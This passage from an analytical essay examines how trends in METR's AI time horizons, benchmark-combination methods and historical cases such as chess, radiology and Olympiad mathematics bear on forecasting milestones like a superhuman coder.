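Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks can differ. A task's difficulty is the value of f for its length, plus one adjustment for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The model also allows for similar results when one system attempts the same task repeatedly. In 83% of system-task pairs, all the attempts ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on length and ability, as in the shared-slope method. Most of the difference between tasks of equal length therefore comes from something stable rather than luck.

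Nguyen and Fithian fitted the methods on four fifths of the task families, predicted results on the rest, and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both new models beat the shared-slope version on all 12. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis hardly changes the starting point of a forecast made in 2026.

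A doubling on the flat stretch takes only a small gain in ability, so it doesn't mean the same thing as a doubling elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on this suite than of how long a task AI can do.

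The difference could matter beyond 30 hours, where the suite Nguyen and Fithian analyzed ends. Suppose ability keeps rising at the pace that now doubles the horizon every four months. The horizon would then go from 30 to 240 hours in 12 months if the curve f keeps its slope, 24 months if f becomes twice as steep, and six months if it becomes half as steep. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the slope to stay the same, because f depends on which tasks people build, and nobody has built the tasks beyond 30 hours yet.

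If METR did build them, f would show how much harder they were but not why. Both models use one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability. Nguyen and Fithian list this among the conditions for time horizons to be meaningful, but they assume it rather than test it. A steep stretch of f might come from task length, or from the designers giving longer tasks less feedback. Only in the second case would the trend overshoot a milestone that comes with good feedback.

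The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. Replying to Moss's (2026) reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who finished them. Researchers estimated the rest, and METR reckons that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too long on average, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates.

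Moss looked at how ability grows over time, which Nguyen and Fithian left out of their models. He fitted four shapes of growth to METR's data, and all four fit about equally well, so METR's results leave the shape of the trend open as well as its cause. If the doubling time stays constant, systems reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and if doubling speeds up, they reach it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years of work, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. If growth levels off, systems almost never reach even one month.

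### Constant and widening lags

Forecasters can learn more by splitting the results, for example by subject or required reliability, and fitting a trend to each part. The important measure is the lag in months between these trends, as it is for test scores and maintainers' verdicts.

When two horizons double equally fast, the time lag between them stays constant. If one is four times as long as the other and both double every four months, the shorter one is always two doublings, or eight months, behind.

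If they double at different rates, the lag grows. Suppose two horizons both start at one hour, but one doubles every four months and the other every six. The slower one reaches two hours after six months instead of four, so it is two months behind. It reaches 64 hours after 36 months instead of 24, a lag of 12 months. In general, after n doublings the lag is

n × (T₂ − T₁)

where T₁ and T₂ are the faster and slower doubling times.

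These cases are hard to tell apart from a short series. After a year, the horizons in the second example are eight hours and four hours. The confidence interval for a single METR horizon often extends a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster could easily mistake the widening lag for a small constant one or for no lag at all. For a milestone at 64 hours, that mistake would make the forecast up to a year too early.

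### Trends at 50% and 80% success

Higher reliability appears to lag by a constant amount of time. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, so it trails by 2.3 doublings, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months.

The parallel trends in METR's 50% and 80% horizons are weaker evidence of a constant reliability lag than they look, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve for each model. The 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by a fraction that depends only on the curve's slope. When METR compared ways of fitting the curves, one slope shared by all models predicted unseen tasks best. With a shared slope, the fraction is the same for every model, so the two trends have to be parallel. The data contain too little information about each model's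 slope to show convincingly whether the lag is changing.

A few odd failures on very easy tasks made the lag between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons appear to widen. On METR's curve, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon a little over one hour, a ratio of ten or more instead of the earlier four to six. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, the 80% horizon rose to over two, and the ratio returned to a little over four. The failures had flattened the whole curve, which lengthened the 50% horizon even though they made the model's record worse.

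There is also a dispute about what 80% success should mean when tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty. It could mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task picked at random. The second is more demanding, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest raise it. Moss estimated that the random-task horizon is about a tenth as long as the average-difficulty one, and said that METR's figures overstate what AI can do at 80%. METR's researchers replied that their method comes closer to the random-task meaning, and one said that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. A forecaster whose milestone requires 80% success therefore can't be sure of the starting horizon, whichever trend is right.

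*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with the rate people achieve on tasks of the same length, and finds a horizon that rises much more steeply. This standard gets easier as tasks get longer, because people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at METR's shortest tasks but in only about half of their attempts at the longer ones. METR points out that many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to AI, which would make the standard too easy. The standard also doesn't suit a milestone like the superhuman coder, for which Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80% success rate regardless of how well people do.

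### Trends by subject

Time horizons vary more between subjects than between success rates. In 2025, METR estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best systems had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require using a computer's graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

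A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, so computer use appeared to lag by a large but constant amount. The cause may have had little to do with task length. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. If so, better tools for clicking could have removed much of the lag at once, and extending both trend lines would have predicted computer-use milestones too late. METR doubted that clicking explained everything, since models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

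Self-driving is the clearest example of a widening lag. METR used a different method there, based on how long Tesla's system drives between failures, and found a doubling time of about 20 months. Compared with a subject whose doubling time is four months, self-driving falls another 16 months behind with each doubling.

METR chose not to fit a trend for video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, but this figure would be almost meaningless as a measure of its ability, because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. METR also ran a smaller model on 3,000 questions with a known amount of relevant video. Each doubling of that amount lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, which is consistent with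 no effect.

Two suites in the same subject can also produce different trends. In the 2025 paper, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite, though both consist of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the human task times explain the difference. The SWE-bench times are estimates for someone who already knows the code, and they may understate how long a newcomer would take, especially on easier tasks. If they are right, the lag between two suites can appear to widen only because people measured task length differently.

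Computer security is closer to software than driving is, and its trend is also closer to the software trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well systems find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the 80% horizon on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon on software tasks. If both horizons started at one hour and kept doubling at these rates, the security horizon would reach 160 hours less than four months after the software horizon.

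That small difference may not be real. Leaving out any one model shifts the estimated security doubling time to between 4.1 and 5 months. Only three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have meant a lag of more than two years at 160 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The suite also has only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI notes that a larger sample could contain long tasks that are harder or easier for AI, so its security trend depends on the mix of tasks as much as METR's does.

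### Many benchmarks on one scale

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks, so that no single suite's peculiarities determine the trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and fitted all of them together:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

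Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. This allows a much longer series than any single benchmark does, because new benchmarks can be added to the scale as old ones saturate.

The capability scale has no natural unit, so Ho and colleagues converted it into METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was only 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, although it covers the same subject as METR's suite. But few models had both measures. Capability and horizons have also both risen steadily over time, and any two series that do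 this will be strongly correlated, so the match doesn't show that the same skills produce both.

The method does not show separate skills, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. In their own results, Anthropic's models do better than the scale predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some of Google's show the reverse. A separate analysis of essentially the same data found a second dimension, which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Progress on vision would raise the general score without bringing a coding-only milestone closer.

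*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) works with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. On those tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). The method can then assign a human time to a task that no person has attempted.

They tested this on Cybench, a set of security challenges for which we know how long the first successful human team took. For 92% of the tasks, the estimate was between half and twice the actual time. However, they excluded the tasks that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. Those tasks are the most likely to be unusually hard for AI relative to their human time.

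BRIDGE treats all difficulty as if it were length. Suppose a one-hour task gives no feedback, and models fail it as often as they fail METR's typical four-hour tasks. BRIDGE would estimate that the task takes a person four hours. That is wrong as an estimate of human time, but it is close to what a forecaster needs. If forecasters could run a sample of a milestone's own tasks through BRIDGE, they could place those tasks on METR's scale with every difficulty included, and would not need to correct for feedback or code size separately.

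This only works for milestones that AI has partly reached, since some models have to succeed at the tasks. It also requires tasks to keep their order of difficulty as models improve. If developers train models mainly on work that a program can grade, tasks that a program can't grade will become relatively harder and move up the difficulty scale.

The two methods also give different doubling times. Liu and colleagues find about six months, at both 50% and 80% success. Ho and colleagues give about five in their text, but their conversion formula yields about four. Going from a two-hour to a 160-hour horizon would take 38 months at six months per doubling and 25 months at four. Despite this difference, both papers describe their results as broadly in line with METR's.

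### Varying the feedback on purpose

An experiment could directly separate the effect of task length from the effect of feedback. Researchers would prepare two versions of each task, only one of which would include a test script that the worker could run at any time. Both versions would have the same instructions and the same final scoring, which would use hidden tests so that a system couldn't pass by fitting its work to the script.

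People would also have to attempt both versions, because they are likely to be slower without feedback. If a task takes people one hour with the script and two without, METR's measure of length already includes part of the difficulty. The experiment should therefore compare success rates at equal human times. Suppose systems succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks with feedback and 40% without it. The log-odds differ by 0.81, which at 0.6 per doubling is about 1.4 doublings, or between five and six months of progress.

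Researchers would need about 95 tasks of each kind to detect a difference of that size reliably. They would need fewer if each task came in both versions, but running a system more times on each task would help little, since most repeated attempts end the same way. They would also have to repeat the comparison at several task lengths, in case missing feedback does more harm in longer tasks, and with several generations of models, to learn whether the lag is constant or widening.

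Some existing work comes close to this design. Kwa and colleagues deliberately made one of their search tasks messier, but the change also more than doubled the time people needed for it. AISI kept its tasks the same and varied the limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time at five of AISI's six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time, so the obstacle had been the limit rather than the task's length.

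## Chess, radiology and mathematics: milestones reached on one measure first

We can't yet check most guesses about how METR's trend will miss a software milestone, but we know how most of the older forecasts about chess, radiology and mathematics turned out. In each field, people saw a narrow ability improve and expected something larger to come with it.

### Chess champions without general intelligence

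Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated D points above an opponent should score, on average, a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to task length. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by having them play one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line. It finds one notable jump, in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress, and attributes part of it to new hardware.

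Some early forecasts were too optimistic about chess itself. In 1968, David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. A program first achieved a master's rating in 1981, and programs beat grandmasters in 1988. Programs improved more slowly than McCarthy and Newell expected, but this wasn't a shortfall on other dimensions, because the bet was only about chess.

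IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Six games are weak evidence of who is stronger. On the Elo curve, a machine rated 50 points below Kasparov would score about 2.6 points on average, less than one win short of Deep Blue's result. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that machines did not overtake the best human in ratings until 2006. Part of the nine-year difference may come from hardware, since Deep Blue was a specialized machine. Still, even a milestone as simple as "better than the world champion" can have two dates, depending on whether it means winning a match or having a higher rating.

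Many people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, so they expected a machine champion to do much more than play chess. Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote in 1949 that programming a computer to play chess had no practical importance, but he hoped it would help solve more significant problems.

The methods that won at chess were of little use elsewhere. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, attributes the machines' success to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scores for positions, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. A library of chess openings doesn't help a machine hold a conversation. If the milestone was general intelligence, chess machines lacked the breadth and didn't gain it as their ratings rose, so extending the rating trend would never have reached the milestone.

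The same belief could also make a forecast too late. Someone who thought championship chess required general intelligence might not have expected a machine champion until machines could converse and reason about everyday life. That is overshoot, because those abilities are harder than anything chess requires.

Moravec used the result to support a forecast of general ability. He estimated that chess machines reached champion level with about 3% of the human brain's processing power, and reconciled this with his scale by suggesting that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with 3% efficiency. But if the machines had needed 30%, he could equally have suggested 30% efficiency, so the match was a weak test of his scale.

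### Reading images and doing a radiologist's job

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. The argument seemed compelling because deep learning's success at diagnosing images had helped start the AI boom.

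Radiology has no single measure of skill like chess's Elo rating. A system's accuracy depends on the type of scan and what the system is looking for, so a good result on one type doesn't show that it can read the rest. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Smithsonian Magazine that even a system that reads certain images more reliably on average than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that people wouldn't. Hinton's forecast may therefore hold for some kinds of image, but it failed for the profession as a whole.

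The number of radiologists has grown. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff rose 55% after 2016, to 400. Radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology jobs will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

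None of these figures measures what AI can do. The number of radiologists a country needs depends on how many scans its doctors order and how long each one takes. If AI cut the time per scan by 20% but the number of scans rose by 31%, hospitals would still need about 5% more radiologists. The radiologists CNN interviewed think demand for imaging and an aging population are probably driving the growth. Regulation can also hide a change in capability. If the law required a doctor to sign every report, hospitals would keep employing radiologists even if AI never made a mistake.

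Hospitals could also have good reason to keep both radiologists and AI systems. Suppose an AI system misses 2% of tumors and a radiologist misses 3%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.06% of tumors. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because some tumors are hard for both to see, and a person checking a system that is nearly always right may stop looking carefully.

But the prediction also failed partly because of limits in AI's capability. Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Radiologists also advise other doctors, help choose which scans a patient needs, and perform procedures. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that an AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney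 image, but she still interprets scans.

Hinton's forecast therefore covered too little of the job, since reading images is only part of what radiologists do. It was also wrong about the economics, since AI that makes radiologists faster doesn't necessarily reduce the need for them. The employment figures don't show which mistake mattered more. Gans separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice to stop training radiologists, and the advice needed much stronger assumptions. Even if AI had come to read every scan better than people do, the advice would have been wrong if the rest of the work, or the demand for scans, had grown enough.

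### An Olympiad medal that came early

In mathematics, forecasters mostly expected the measured result later than it came. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for secondary-school students with six problems, each worth seven points. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that an AI system could win a gold medal by 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, put it above 16%.

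A forecasting tournament that year produced similar estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts put the probability of a gold medal by the date it was actually won at 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, put it at 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three other AI benchmarks. Over all 38 questions resolved so far, which also cover topics such as climate and nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. That rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

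In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's system worked under the same time limits as the students, had no tools or internet access, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language.

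The medal was a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings from a US team coach. The five solved problems were rated 25 or lower. The sixth, which neither system solved, was rated 50. A specialized Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold. Christiano had worried about this kind of luck, and gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving a year's hardest problem.

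The systems' reliability impressed Epoch AI. Each could submit only one solution per problem, and they made no logical errors in the five proofs, although no program could check proofs written in ordinary language.

### From problems with known answers to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

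Forecasters were still too cautious a few months before that. In May 2026, traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and thought a score between 60% and 80% was most likely.

Epoch AI corrected the benchmark during this period and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections can't explain most of such a large rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for earlier scores, which could have given its models an advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had withheld. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that access helped.

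The results were very different on problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested systems on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and four other leading models resolved none. After further attempts that cost over $220,000 in total, Astra had resolved five.

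Most of this gap probably comes from difficulty. Mathematicians already knew how to solve the Tier 4 problems, but they had failed for decades to settle many of the conjectures. The format also matters. FrontierMath scores only the final answer, so a system can succeed with an incomplete argument. In Lean, a system with the right argument can still fail, because it may first have to reconstruct standard results that the Lean library lacks. Poor feedback can't explain the gap, because Lean checks a proof completely. In September, it was still too early to conclude from the saturation of Tier 4 that AI could solve important open problems on demand.

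But the gap may be closing fast. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the 4,000 long-standing problems it tried (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). That is about 9%, though the problems vary in difficulty and OpenAI hasn't said which ones the model failed. Only 127 of the solutions came with Lean proofs, which are code that guarantees their logic. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all three without Lean proofs (Zvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026).

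Formal checking still leaves work for people. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but mathematicians who want to understand the result have to work out which argument the code uses.

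AI is also improving at writing proofs that people have to judge. In February 2026, public models gave confident proofs for all ten problems in First Proof, a set drawn from mathematicians' unpublished research, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. For seven of the ten problems in a second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade, as Adamczewski and Bloom note. The rounds used different problems and systems, so the rise from two to seven is only a rough measure of progress.

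It's harder to tell how well AI chooses which questions to pursue. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result) than to prove it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Those figures depend on what researchers choose to disclose and predate OpenAI's October results.

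### Far ahead in mathematics, behind in most offices

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that this unevenness could become extreme. He thinks AI could be vastly better than people at formal subjects for several years while doing worse than people at most office jobs. By "vastly" he means that AI could formally prove or disprove, within a few hours, any statement for which a mathematician could have found an informal proof in, say, ten years.

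Hilton's argument starts from how easily a computer can check mathematics. In board games and video games, where a program can also score every attempt, AI became superhuman with relatively little research effort. To go beyond human mathematicians, developers would need a large supply of suitable new problems and a reliable way to translate informal mathematics into formal language, both of which Hilton thinks are achievable.

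Most office work has vaguer goals, and it can take months to learn whether a decision was right. AI should still improve at it, partly because skills carry over from other training. But where that isn't enough, companies would have to collect expensive feedback from real work, and building the systems to do that might take years. Hilton therefore finds a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible. He also extended OpenAI's revenue projections and got AI revenue of about 1% of world GDP by 2033, which seemed to him too little for very broad automation.

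The forecast leaves out any speedup of AI research by AI itself. In the replies, Greenblatt argues that this exclusion may account for much of Hilton's conclusion. AI that was superhuman at every task a computer can check easily could do a lot of the coding in AI research, and faster research could then shorten the lag on office jobs. He also suspects that training AI to check informal proofs would improve it at other subjects, such as software. The Olympiad proofs give this some support, since the systems wrote them in ordinary language. Greenblatt still finds Hilton's conclusion plausible.

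AI has also made steady progress on office work, though the evidence is less striking than the mathematics results. Researchers at MIT had experienced workers in various jobs grade AI's work on text-based tasks. In late 2025, about 65% of it was good enough to use without edits, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers project 80% to 95% by 2029, but Fortune reports that they think widespread automation may still be some distance away where errors have serious consequences. An AI that succeeds at separate tasks may also still fail at a whole job, because a small chance of failure at each task adds up over a long project.

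### How often forecasts fail this way

Three selected cases can show that a measured ability and its expected consequences may arrive years apart, but they can't show how often this happens. Chess and radiology are well known partly because the expected consequences didn't follow, and people have less reason to retell forecasts in which the ability and its consequences arrived together.

The cases also give forecasters no simple correction. Many people expected the Olympiad medal and the Tier 4 scores later than they came, while Hinton and those who equated chess with general intelligence expected the wider consequences too early. Forecasters will shorten all their estimates if they remember only the mathematics forecasts, and lengthen them if they are impressed by how new gaps keep appearing.

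To learn how common each error is, researchers need forecasts made before anyone knows which questions will be interesting. The 2022 tournament collected forecasts this way. On its four AI benchmark questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including some about labor force participation and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. Researchers can then check whether the forecasters who expected the benchmark results too late also expected the economic effects too early.

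## Adding gaps and changing the anchor

When forecasters expect METR's trend to mispredict a milestone, they can adjust the trend's slope or the time horizon it has to reach, as the 2025 superhuman coder forecast did. They can also follow the trend only part of the way and estimate separately how long each missing capability will take. Or they can replace the time horizon with a different *anchor*, the measured quantity to which a forecast ties its milestone. The *AI 2027* forecasters have tried all of these.

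### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

The benchmarks and gaps model starts at RE-Bench saturation, a score of 1.5. In April 2025 the best score was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and got a saturation date in 2026. But they had to assume the curve's ceiling, so their forecasts were less certain than the fit. Lifland's 80% interval for the date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

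They then listed what a system with that score would still lack. METR's paper on RE-Bench had named four differences between the benchmark and real AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic added specialization, cost and speed, and a last entry for anything they had missed. Each gap ends at a milestone that adds one requirement to the earlier ones. The table gives Lifland's and FutureSearch's median estimates of the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

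| Gap | What the AI system must newly be able to do | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests supplied | 18 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines of code in files totaling over 500,000 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work without supplied tests, from a vague description | 6 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that connect to each other | 1.4 | 2 |
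| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times more agents than there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 74.6 |

Jurkovic's medians add up to 32.6 months.

The model converts these months into calendar time by speeding up the search for better algorithms as AI improves. In the forecast's example, AI makes that search 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, and should make it 1.87 times as fast halfway across the gaps. Better algorithms made up half of progress in 2024, and the other half, more computing power, doesn't speed up in the model. Overall progress at the halfway point is therefore about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, and at that pace ten months of gap take seven calendar months.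 The programming error in the original code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87, which would have cut the seven months to five.

### Why the medians don't simply add up

The median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take one, three or nine months. Each has a median of three months, so the medians sum to six. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, so the median total is ten. A gap can take much longer than its median but not much less time, so one slow gap is enough to push the total well above six.

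Lifland's gap estimates are skewed in the same way. His interval for the feedback gap extends 39 months above the median and only about five below it.

If the two gaps in the example were always short together or long together, the possible totals would be 2, 6 and 18 months, and the median would be 6. Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7, which lies between independence and perfect correlation. With that correlation between all seven of Lifland's gaps, and a lognormal distribution for each, the median total is roughly 50 months instead of 42.5.

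Adding the gaps also assumes that each one starts to close only after the previous one has closed, but AI companies make models cheaper while also training them on longer tasks. If all seven gaps began closing on the day of RE-Bench saturation and took the times in the table to close, the superhuman coder would arrive when the slowest gap closed. The longest median is 18 months for Lifland and 18.3 for FutureSearch, so most of their disagreement would disappear.

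Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this problem by defining each gap as the progress still needed after AI systems have crossed the earlier ones. The sum of the gaps is then correct if the forecaster has subtracted from each one whatever the earlier progress already covers. Much of the dispute about feedback is over this subtraction.

### Three estimates of the feedback gap

Lifland initially thought the feedback gap should be small, because a system that can finish a difficult month-long project has probably dealt with many parts that had no tests of their own. But he and others had repeatedly seen AI improve surprisingly fast at tasks that are easy to evaluate, with less effect on real work than they expected.

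He based his numbers on best-of-K, a method in which an AI system attempts a task K times and keeps the attempt with the highest score. It works only if something supplies a score. In Lifland and Jurkovic, his estimate is a chain of three guesses:

- Losing best-of-K and other feedback during the work would set AI systems back by 1 to 18 months.
- That loss is 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so the full setback is 2 to 20 times as large.
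- Crossing the first two gaps will already have done 50% to 90% of the work, so 10% to 50% of it remains.

Multiplying the medians gives

4.2 months × 6.3 × 0.22 ≈ 6 months

(The published text gives the second factor as 2 to 10. But 5% of the way implies a factor of 20, and only 20 reproduces the published interval of 0.8 to 45 months. With 10, the median would be about four months.)

Jurkovic estimated the gap in two ways. The first started from best-of-K, which was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench and represented about a third of the feedback problem. The whole problem would therefore take 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic expected systems that could do very long tasks to have solved half of it already, leaving 6 to 12 months.

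The second method compared the messier and cleaner groups of tasks in METR's suite. On tasks shorter than an hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved the best success rate in the messier group, about 60%, in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that level in the cleaner group 15 months earlier, in November 2023. On longer tasks, o1 reached about 10% in the messier group in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o passed 10% in the cleaner group. Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more like those in the milestone.

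The final estimate of three months is below what either route gives. Halving the seven-month lag, as on the first route, would give 3.5 months, but Jurkovic doesn't mention doing this in the forecast. The lag is unreliable. At a 10% success rate, a few lucky attempts could change which model passed the level first. Messiness includes problems other than poor feedback, which makes the lag too long as a measure of feedback alone. But even the messier METR tasks are much tidier than real research, which makes it too short.

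FutureSearch differed most from the others here, with a median of 18.3 months. In a post explaining the dissent, co-author Dan Schwarz points out that AI systems learn from human raters, from models that imitate human raters, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. He argues that if a task takes a person six months, preparing an example or verifying an answer may also take about six months, and developing an AI system that can do the task is unlikely to be much faster.

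This argument supports a long gap but not one of 18 months. The feedback milestone involves projects of about a month, although Lifland and Jurkovic expected the horizon to grow to about six months by the end. A company could have people prepare many examples at once, or use records of finished projects. It would then have to wait six months only once, and only if the training examples have to be as long as the tasks.

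FutureSearch gave other reasons in the forecast. On RE-Bench, much of the AI agents' success came from adjusting the starting settings and checking the score, which they couldn't do if there were no score. Real projects also have to satisfy dozens of people whose goals conflict, change, and may never be written down, so an AI system would need a good memory and an understanding of what the organization wants. But FutureSearch also expected AI systems to plan well by this stage, and thought it helped that the milestone covers only coding for AI research.

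Most of the difference between Lifland's and FutureSearch's estimates could come from the last step of Lifland's chain. Without that step, his medians give a feedback gap of 27 months. He then assumed that learning to do long projects in large codebases would close 78% of that gap. If it closed only about a third, 18 months would remain, which is FutureSearch's estimate. FutureSearch didn't use this chain, but Schwarz says they disagreed about the extent to which longer horizons already solve the problem.

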